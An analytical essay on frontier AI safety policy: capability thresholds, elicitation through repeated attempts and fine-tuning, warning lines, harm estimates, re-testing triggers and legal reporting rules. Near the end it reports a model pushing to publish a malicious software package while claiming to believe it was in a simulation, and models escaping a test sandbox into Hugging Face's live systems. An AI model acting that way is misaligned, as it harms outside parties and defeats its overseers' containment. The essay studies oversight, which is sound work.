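Extra computing can also allow more attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. In general, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per try and k is the number of tries. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the 20 tries would cost $200.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hackers usually can, because an exploit either gives access or doesn't. Without a way to check, the user has 20 answers, about 19 of them wrong, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back to 5%. Brilliantov and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. When they ran three agents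 independently, the best submission beat 71.8% of human entries on average, but the one the agents judged best beat only 67.8%. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, so repeated attempts help a novice much less.

Repeated attempts also help only if a failed attempt doesn't prevent the next one. An attacker with a copy of a program can crash it a thousand times in private, but a live login page may lock the account after a few failures, which keeps the attacker's chance of success close to the original 5%.

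Independence between attempts is the hardest condition to verify. A model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake 20 times, and an average can hide this. If a model always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95, its score is 5% after one try and after 20. McFadyen and colleagues found large differences between tests when they split a fixed budget across ten shorter attempts instead of spending it on one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models generally gained less from the extra attempts than older ones.

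Real attackers can also do better than the formula, because they learn from failure. Wei and colleagues gave an openly available programming model a set of hacking challenges from a high-school competition, and it averaged 58% on the first try. Using one high-end graphics processor for eight hours, for less than $36, they improved on that score by more than 40%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt was the most effective method, and it beat plain repetition.

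### Fine-tuning and changes of version

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it may need very little data. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 successful runs it had produced on practice challenges, and it then did better on challenges it had not seen. Longer training made the model more likely to solve a practice challenge on its first try, but its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from many tries.

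*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model use abilities already within its reach from training that gives it new ones. The distinction matters for a rating because thorough testing before release could in principle find the first kind of ability, but not one that somebody adds a year later. The 33 examples look like the first kind, since the model had produced them all itself.

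A closed model can also change for its users when the developer replaces the version behind a name. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. What "Mythos Preview" can do therefore depends on the version.

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, tried to count such changes by examining 143 changelogs (developers' lists of what they have altered) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article about the results on an OECD website, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from a widely used model), and 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

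The analysts sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. An update could raise risk if it added features, improved abilities or widened access. Their examples of updates that deserve a full risk assessment include web search for Mistral's chatbot, a longer maximum reply for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones, which gave the model more users but no new abilities. Updated models scored higher than the original releases on general tests, by 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. The analysts report no tests of dangerous abilities, so the 61.1% is the share of updates that might merit a closer look, not the share shown to raise risk.

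The 61.1% figure also can't be a share of all 143 notes, because 87 notes would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%. The analysts may have counted individual changes within the notes, or left some notes out. The figure excludes changes that developers never announced.

Even an announced update can surprise its developer. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it praised one who said they had stopped taking medication. Developers also give later improvements little attention in their policies. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework 25% on this point because the company promised to allow for uncertainty about later improvements but didn't specify by how much.

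### When the world changes and the model doesn't

A model's contribution to harm depends on what else its users have access to. OpenAI's biology threat model assumes that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using a model gets the plan right half the time and the bench work right one time in 50. The chance of getting both right is 1%. If a laboratory service took over the bench work and succeeded one time in five, the chance would rise to 10%, even though the model and its advice hadn't changed.

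Falling prices have a similar effect. If a model solves a task once in 200 tries on average, an attacker who can afford 20 tries has about a 10% chance of success. If the price falls tenfold, the same money buys 200 tries and the chance rises to 63%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, although that figure includes newer models that do the same work for less.

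Scaffolds can also leak, as the one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, did by accident in March 2026. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the danger from such a leak depends on how closely the scaffold is tailored to one model. A scaffold that works well with any model could improve many models at once, including some whose developers never tested them with it.

Risk can also fall while a model stays the same. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, an exploit for it stops working on every updated machine. Similarly, if an account locks after a few failed logins, a model no longer benefits from having 20 tries. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds refer to "well-defended" targets, so better defences could in principle bring an unchanged model back below a threshold.

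There is little evidence on how quickly defenders benefit from AI. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents that solve hacking challenges with agents that investigate break-ins using security records. The attacking agents' success kept rising as they spent more, while the strongest models were close to their best at investigation after about 20 tool calls. Good investigation is therefore cheap, but spending more doesn't improve it nearly as much as it improves attacks. The comparison leaves out fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, which may be where defenders have the most to gain.

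### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, the developer sees the requests, limits how much computing power they use, decides who may fine-tune the model, and can withdraw a tool that proves dangerous. The developer can't do any of this with a copy running on someone else's machine, and can't recall the copy.

After release, anyone can make all the improvements above. Wei and colleagues got their gains from an open-weight model without help from its developer or from any stronger model. Users can also change the budget limit. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), doubling the token limit raised the passes on two construction tasks from one in eight to four in four. The sample is tiny, but the models ran on local machines, so no outsider would have known about the change.

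People who hold the weights can also train the model together with its scaffold, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, for one small open model, training them together scored more than 20 points higher than adding the same scaffold after training.

This may require less human skill as AI agents learn to do the training. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents can train other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. However, *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that on harder tasks, a larger budget helped agents refine their initial strategy but not find a better one.

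Nobody can keep a complete record of how an open-weight model is modified after release. One person fine-tunes it, another merges the result with a third person's version, and a company installs that on a private server with its own tools. The original developer's tests cover only the model it released. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a closed model, which gives some warning while the developer can still restrict access. But whoever rates an open-weight model before release has to allow for what the most capable outsider could make of it for as long as copies exist.

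## Setting the threshold and a warning line below it

To leave room for later improvements, a developer needs a definite line to stay below, and a capability threshold written in words doesn't provide one. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for new weapons depended at the time on whether a model could "significantly help" certain teams, and Anthropic conceded that, taken at face value, those words already covered many models. It rewrote that threshold the following month. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds that all companies would share, and argues that agreeing on vague wording is worth less than agreeing on a measurement.

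### Four ways to place an indicative threshold

Once an evaluator has chosen a test, the hardest judgement is what score shows that a system has the skill. OpenAI used four methods to set that score for the biology tests in its GPT-6 Astra card: a percentile of expert scores, the consensus of a panel, comparison with a simple tool, and a survey of specialists.

Three of the four tests for High in biology have thresholds at the 80th percentile of experts who took the same test. The thresholds are 31% for virology troubleshooting (the virologist at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%), 54% for repairing published laboratory protocols, and 36.4% for 156 questions about errors in unpublished ones. A model above the threshold scores higher than about four in five of those experts. But the panels are small. OpenAI had 12 experts for the unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile is roughly the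 third-best score. If those 12 were a random sample of their profession, a 90% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile would run from the sixth-best score to the best.

The 80th percentile is also a convention. On the published protocols, Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 45% was below the threshold but above the median scientist's 42%. A novice with no expert to ask might gain a great deal from a median scientist's help, so a lower threshold would be just as easy to defend.

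For the 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, OpenAI used the answer that experts chose most often on each question, which gave a threshold of 80%. A panel's most common answers are usually more accurate than its average member's because individual mistakes cancel out, so the threshold is fairly strict and doesn't depend on one or two outstanding people. But the panel's answer is wrong when most members make the same mistake. Because the test is short, the result is also sensitive to scoring rules. Whether Astra was above or below the threshold depended on how the equivalent of 16 refused questions was scored.

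A free tool can serve as the baseline for tasks that people don't do by hand. In one test for the Critical level, the model sees measurements for 5,000 variants of the shell of AAV, a virus that researchers use to deliver genes, and predicts how well another 1,100 will package DNA. A perfect ranking scores 1. ESM-2, an openly available AI model of proteins, scores 0.288, and Astra scored 0.528. The comparison is easy to repeat, and it shows what a model adds to the tools an attacker could already download. However, the baseline only marks the score above which a model starts to add something. OpenAI took expert advice and set the threshold at 0.600, about twice the baseline.

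A test can also be flawed. In an older one, models had to design DNA sequences that beat those of Ledidi, a free program, 90% of the time. Another AI model judged the designs, and OpenAI retired the test partly because a strong model might succeed by copying the judge's mistakes.

OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for three new tests. In one, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. A perfect score is 1, the threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. Specialists can consider things a score leaves out, such as how far the test is from work on a real pathogen. But they have to guess how much danger a result on an unfamiliar test indicates. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set.

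Surveying experts doesn't fix a flawed test either. OpenAI consulted 20 experts before setting a threshold of 30% for identifying which one of five proteins binds to a target. Some versions of the model then inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that exactly one answer was right. With that information, a model could score about 20% by guessing, two-thirds of the threshold.

### Warning lines

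None of these methods identifies the dangerous score exactly, which is one reason to act before a model reaches it. Stelling and colleagues also argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

Google DeepMind (2024) included a margin in the first version of its framework. It planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or take further steps such as making the tests more precise.

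In the current version, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for its critical levels, meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. The alert can be based on expert opinion as well as test scores. If progress becomes too fast for the "safety buffer" to be adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the company finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That makes sense when the original threshold was set too cautiously, but a company in a hurry could use the same rule to dismiss a warning.

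Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro before it, reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the model card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that archives AI companies' documents. Once two models in a row have crossed a warning line, crossing it again gives no new warning. The company then has to rely on its full assessments or draw another line closer to the critical level.

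Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels of April 2026 are a way to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company has since updated. Unlike an alert threshold, which marks a point on the way to severe harm, a tracked level describes a lesser harm that matters in itself. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

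A model will probably become capable of the lesser harm first, so a tracked level also gives some warning of the critical level. Google DeepMind has not set a tracked level for cyberattacks, the area where its models have already reached the alert threshold.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a "6x scaling buffer", which it later dropped. The buffer was meant to keep the test line far enough below the real threshold to allow for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. To avoid rushed work, it also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing one round three days late.

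Anthropic's current policy describes its thresholds in words, but one works somewhat like a warning line. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At that stage, a fairly simple argument for safety may be enough. For automated research, Anthropic says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

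Anthropic has also acted early without a formal warning line. In February 2026, it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. It had promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

### How wide the gap should be

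Suppose that a score of S on some test corresponds to the capability threshold, and that a developer draws its warning line at a lower score, W. In the worst case, a model scores just under W, and nobody reacts until the next test. If scores rise at a rate r and the interval between tests is T, the score has by then risen by r × T. Preparing safeguards takes a further time P, during which the score rises by another r × P. The first test may also have understated the model's ability by some error e. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the gap between W and S must be at least:

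gap = r × (T + P) + e

OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose by 49 points in about three months in 2025, or roughly 16 points a month. At that rate, scores would cross a warning line set 10 points below the threshold about three weeks before they reached the threshold.

A realistic gap is much wider. A developer that tests every month, takes two months to prepare safeguards and allows five points for error needs a gap of 54 points. If the capability threshold were 80% (an invented figure), the warning line would be at 26%. GPT-5, which scored 27% in August 2025, would have crossed it six months before OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity.

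With six months between tests, the gap would be about 136 points, more than the whole scale, so no warning line on that test could work. If the developer builds its safeguards in advance, P falls to zero, and with monthly tests the gap shrinks to about 21 points.

If the warning line gives too little notice, the developer has to stop work until the safeguards are in place. After finding in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for using the model internally and paused any work that did not meet them until it did.

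Scores rise in steps as new models arrive, rather than at the steady rate used in the formula. A developer that tested only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have seen the whole 49-point rise between one test and the next. The gap between the warning line and the threshold should therefore be at least as wide as the largest jump the developer expects between two tests. Gains also get smaller near the top of the percentage scale, since a model at 76% can gain at most 24 more points.

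The error term has to cover both chance and weak elicitation. At a score of 80% on a 60-question test, chance alone gives a standard error of about five points. Weak elicitation can cause a much larger error, and it always makes the model look less capable than it is. AISI's hypothetical model, whose score rose from 5% to 30% with a larger token budget, would need an allowance of 25 points for weak elicitation alone. If the developer has set S too high or too low, the warning line is off by the same amount.

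A wide gap between the warning line and the threshold also produces false alarms, which can delay releases and burden legitimate users with safeguards they don't need. A developer can reduce these problems by responding to a warning with a modest step first, such as more testing, and adding the most burdensome safeguards only when the evidence is stronger.

### Limits on harm instead of ability

A developer could instead set its limit on the harm itself, as a number of expected deaths or dollars a year, or as a maximum probability of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues favour stating the acceptable risk this way because outsiders can see it and notice if a company relaxes it. A harm limit can also reflect who gets access to a model. California's SB-53 is a possible reference point. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more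 than $1 billion in damage.

Estimating the harm is the hard part. Anterola and colleagues published a model that estimates it for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from a successful one.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this total among ten types of attack, from phishing to sabotage on a national scale. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

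The next step uses the test score. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts, so the risk model uses a 60% success rate for AI-assisted ransomware attacks. The calculation also assumes that AI increases the number of attempted attacks by 10%. The extra harm is then 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten types of attack, the total is $67.9 billion if the public can use the AI model without special safeguards.

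Finally, they multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year (central estimate) | Range from the baseline's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
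| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To bring the harm below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it is under public access.

The tenfold range in the table covers only the uncertainty in the $500 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the number of extra attempts and the effect of vetting customers, and they call the results illustrative. They estimate the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds at 60% from the simulated attack, but at 8.4% from multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They also leave out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

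A more basic problem is that the test score has little effect on the total. Nearly $50 billion comes from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, for which the calculation assumes the extra attempts and success rates. For an AI model that never completed the simulated attack, the total would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the reference point. A limit of $1 billion would therefore not separate Mythos Preview from much weaker models. The calculation is more useful for comparing forms of release than for deciding when a rating should rise.

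In biology, the same method produces no number. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and would multiply the chances of success at each. But there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to learn from or check the estimates against. Some stages also have several routes. If an attacker has two independent ways to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a model with only one route would understate the risk.

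They describe a possible biological threshold, which would apply if simulations, at their 90th percentile, showed an AI model multiplying the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. The gain would have to come from the physical and hands-on stages, because models already give so much help with information. This calculation needs expert estimates that don't exist yet.

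### A common floor for every company

Shared thresholds would matter most where companies' policies differ. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that would have applied to both. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

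Under the proposal, a single lucky run can still decide the matter. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero to prevent this, but the lower end of the interval it specifies is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.3%. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten. The proposal also outlines higher thresholds for finding flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets, and these matter more now that models have passed the lowest one.

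For automated AI research, Anthropic's policy referred to double the normal rate of progress, which adds 12 months of progress over a year. OpenAI's framework refers to five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, a company makes 15 months of progress in three, which is also 12 months extra. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

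They tested it on Mythos Preview with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 (145), which was released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.58 points a year. For the earlier trend, they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), which also gained 16 points but over 357 days, a rate of 16.36 points a year. The recent rate is about 2.66 times the earlier one, below the limit of 5.

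The ratio measures how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with 2024, not how dangerous Mythos Preview is or how well it does AI research. Both gains were 16 points, so a ratio of 2.66 means that the same improvement took 134 days instead of 357. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to reach the limit.

Anterola and colleagues read the scores from a published document and warn that the scores are imprecise. If each of the four scores were wrong by one point, the ratio could be from 2.1 to 3.4, still below 5. Comparing Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of 3.29, but this comparison doesn't count under the rule because the models were released only 61 days apart.

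The limit of 5 is also less strict than the way it was derived makes it appear. A full year of progress at 2.66 times the old rate would add almost 20 months of extra progress without ever crossing the common threshold, though that rate is well above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic made its test harder to meet in July 2026, and progress must now also be double the fastest extended pace the company has seen without significant help from AI.

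The proposed ratio does not show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more computing power or more staff could produce the same result. Anterola and colleagues argue, however, that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause. The ratio also measures past progress, because a company achieves the gain in a new model before that model can help with any research. A company could lower its ratio by delaying a release, and the index will change as new benchmarks replace old ones.

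Nor does any regulator enforce a shared minimum. California's fines don't cover missing a threshold that other companies accept.

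## Deciding when to test again

A warning line is useful only if someone tests the model soon after it crosses that line. Developers therefore adopt re-evaluation triggers, which are events or intervals that require them to test the model again. A trigger can be a rise in training compute, a scheduled date, a new tool, wider access, fine-tuning, a finding by an outsider, or an incident.

### The triggers companies have set

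The first frameworks set numerical triggers for new tests. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled, and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that gets the same result with half the training compute doubles effective compute. OpenAI's testing team also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board.

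Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) helps to convert these multiples into months. In it, a normal year of progress multiplies effective compute by nine, because compute and the efficiency of the methods each triple. At that pace, growth by a factor of k takes 12 × ln k / ln 9 months. OpenAI's doubling would come about every 3.8 months, Anthropic's fourfold increase every 7.6 months and Google DeepMind's sixfold increase every 9.8 months. The main attraction of a compute trigger is that testing becomes more frequent when progress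 speeds up. If progress went twice as fast, each of these intervals would halve, while a fixed three-month interval would stay the same.

This trigger's main weakness is that it never goes off for a released model whose weights stay the same, however many tools and hours of computing users add. A trigger based on raw compute would probably have missed o1 as well, because reasoning training added little compute relative to the size of the gain. OpenAI's clause about algorithmic breakthroughs would have covered that case if someone had recognised the training method as a breakthrough.

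Testing on a fixed schedule covers models that haven't changed, but short intervals can lead to hurried tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. That finding was part of the background when it lengthened its testing interval to six months.

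The numbers have since given way to descriptions.

| Developer | First rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2× effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Every frontier model meant for release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, major changes in the conditions of use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains (2025) |
| Anthropic | 4× effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for certain new models (2026) |
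| Google DeepMind | 6× effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance (2025) |

Descriptions can cover changes that compute doesn't measure, such as a new tool. But the company decides whether a gain is "meaningful" or a change "significant", and outsiders can't check that decision as they could, in principle, check a doubling of compute. The rule on updates is also slightly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether it has brought an unexpectedly large gain.

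Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Under this version, a Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, old or new, so it can reveal a capability gain in a model the company hasn't changed. Anthropic may analyse similar models together, so each model won't necessarily get new tests. The report only has to be complete up to a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

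Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The report then goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees get the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

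Anthropic's policy describes what an outside review should cover, but it does not list a critical review among the events that require the company to publish a new analysis. METR published such a review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, in which it judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

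### What the law requires after release

Legal duties now overlap with these voluntary rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | Routine reassessment | Events that call for a new one | Deadline for reporting incidents | Main recipient |
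|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | An updated report on the developer's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Material changes in capability, tools, computing per task or use; serious incidents; better test methods | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | A summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets; a yearly review of the framework | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
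| New York, RAISE Act | A yearly review of the framework | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The European code requires the most of developers. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier argument that it is safe, the developer must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at trigger points it defines, for example by time, compute, stage of development or level of user access. These tests partly solve OpenAI's circular problem, because a light automated test can show whether an update needs a more thorough one.

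The code also counts a serious incident or near miss in a similar model as a possible reason to reassess a model, so an incident at one company can oblige its competitors to reassess theirs.

A developer may skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is sensible for a model in a fixed setting. But the developer needs some evidence that nothing has changed, and users can add tools without the developer knowing.

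California's law sets no interval for re-testing a released model. It requires a developer to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and the state can fine it for not following that framework.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this division of labour. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design the practices and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. The report notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. It also argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

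The law's definition of an incident justifies that concern. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test, without hurting anyone, might meet neither condition.

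### How late a test finds a crossing

Suppose that a developer tests a released system every T months and needs D months to run the tests and analyse the results. If the system is equally likely to cross a threshold at any moment between two tests, the next test begins T/2 months after the crossing on average, and up to T months after it at worst. The result arrives D months later:

average delay = T/2 + D

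worst delay = T + D

If a developer tests every six months (T = 6) and gets results a month later (D = 1), it learns of the crossing four months late on average and seven months late at worst. Those values match the slowest timetable allowed for Anthropic's Risk Reports, with six months between reports and a coverage date one month before publication. In that case, the delay applies to the public, since Anthropic's staff may know sooner.

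OpenAI announced its two steps in cybersecurity, to High and then to possible Critical, about six months (183 days) apart. Suppose a system also crossed the two thresholds six months apart. A developer that tests every six months and gets the results a month later would, on average, learn that the system was High two months before it became Critical. But if the system reached High less than a month after a test, as would happen one time in six, it would become Critical up to a month before the developer learned it was High.

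| Months between tests (results take one month) | Average delay | Worst delay | Chance that the system reaches Critical before the developer learns it is High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 months | 2 months | 0% |
| 3 | 2.5 months | 4 months | 0% |
| 6 | 4 months | 7 months | 17% |
| 12 | 7 months | 13 months | 58% |

The table assumes that every test catches a crossing that has already happened. If each test has a probability m of missing it, the average delay grows by T × m/(1 − m). Using invented miss rates, a hurried test every three months that misses half of all crossings finds them after 5.5 months on average, while a careful test every six months that misses one in ten finds them after about 4.7 months. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its interval could therefore speed up detection. The formula also underestimates the delay for bad tests because it treats each miss as independent,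 when a test with a faulty scaffold will probably miss the same ability again.

Scheduled testing matters much less for new models, because developers test them before release. OpenAI warned about Astra while the model was still internal. Event triggers shorten the delay in the same way. If a developer tests a system before giving it a command line, the developer doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled round, and only D remains. Scheduled tests are for changes that no event trigger catches, such as a better scaffold written by a customer.

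### What real use adds

A developer can also learn about a system from the people who use it, because they bring their own tools and budgets and try tasks that evaluators may not have thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed observed misuse among the inputs to its ratings.

Misuse investigations can show how much a model helped a real attacker. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to estimate how much more harm AI had enabled in each, in terms of speed, scale and depth. It concluded that the greater danger lay in faster and broader work at every stage of an attack, not only in the exploits that many commentators focus on. If that is right, a test of exploit-writing alone can miss much of a model's contribution to harm.

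An account ban is harder to interpret. It shows that someone tried to misuse the model and that the developer noticed, but a rise in bans could equally mean a more useful model, more users or a better detector. What the user managed to do before the ban is better evidence of the model's ability than the number of bans.

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because each request in a hacking campaign or weapons project can look harmless on its own. The company said it had caught several attacks on customers' systems only by looking across requests over time. The change is a loss for customers with strict privacy requirements, some of whom chose the service because it kept no data.

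Ordinary traffic is useful for deciding when to test again, even when nobody is misusing the model, because it shows which tools customers connect and how long they let the model work. If customers routinely use 50 million tokens on a task, a rating from a test that stopped at 2.5 million is out of date.

Incident investigations let researchers change one detail of a real event and run it again. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record to make the real setting plainer and ran the event again. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain what it did.

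Monitoring is also much faster than a round of tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour in training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being watched. With such a system, T and D in the delay formula would both be almost zero, but only for behaviour that has already occurred and that the system recognises. Regular tests are still necessary for abilities that nobody has used yet.

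### The Hugging Face incident

The most important evidence of this kind in 2026 came from an accident during testing. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra was not involved.

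The incident was therefore not evidence about Astra's abilities, and OpenAI treated it separately from the test results that raised Astra's rating. But OpenAI gave both the incident and the test results as reasons for slowing its development of new models in August. The incident led OpenAI to reassess how well it could contain and monitor its models. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on the largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every training run and test in which a model used tools. After the incident, it extended monitoring to all such training runs and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

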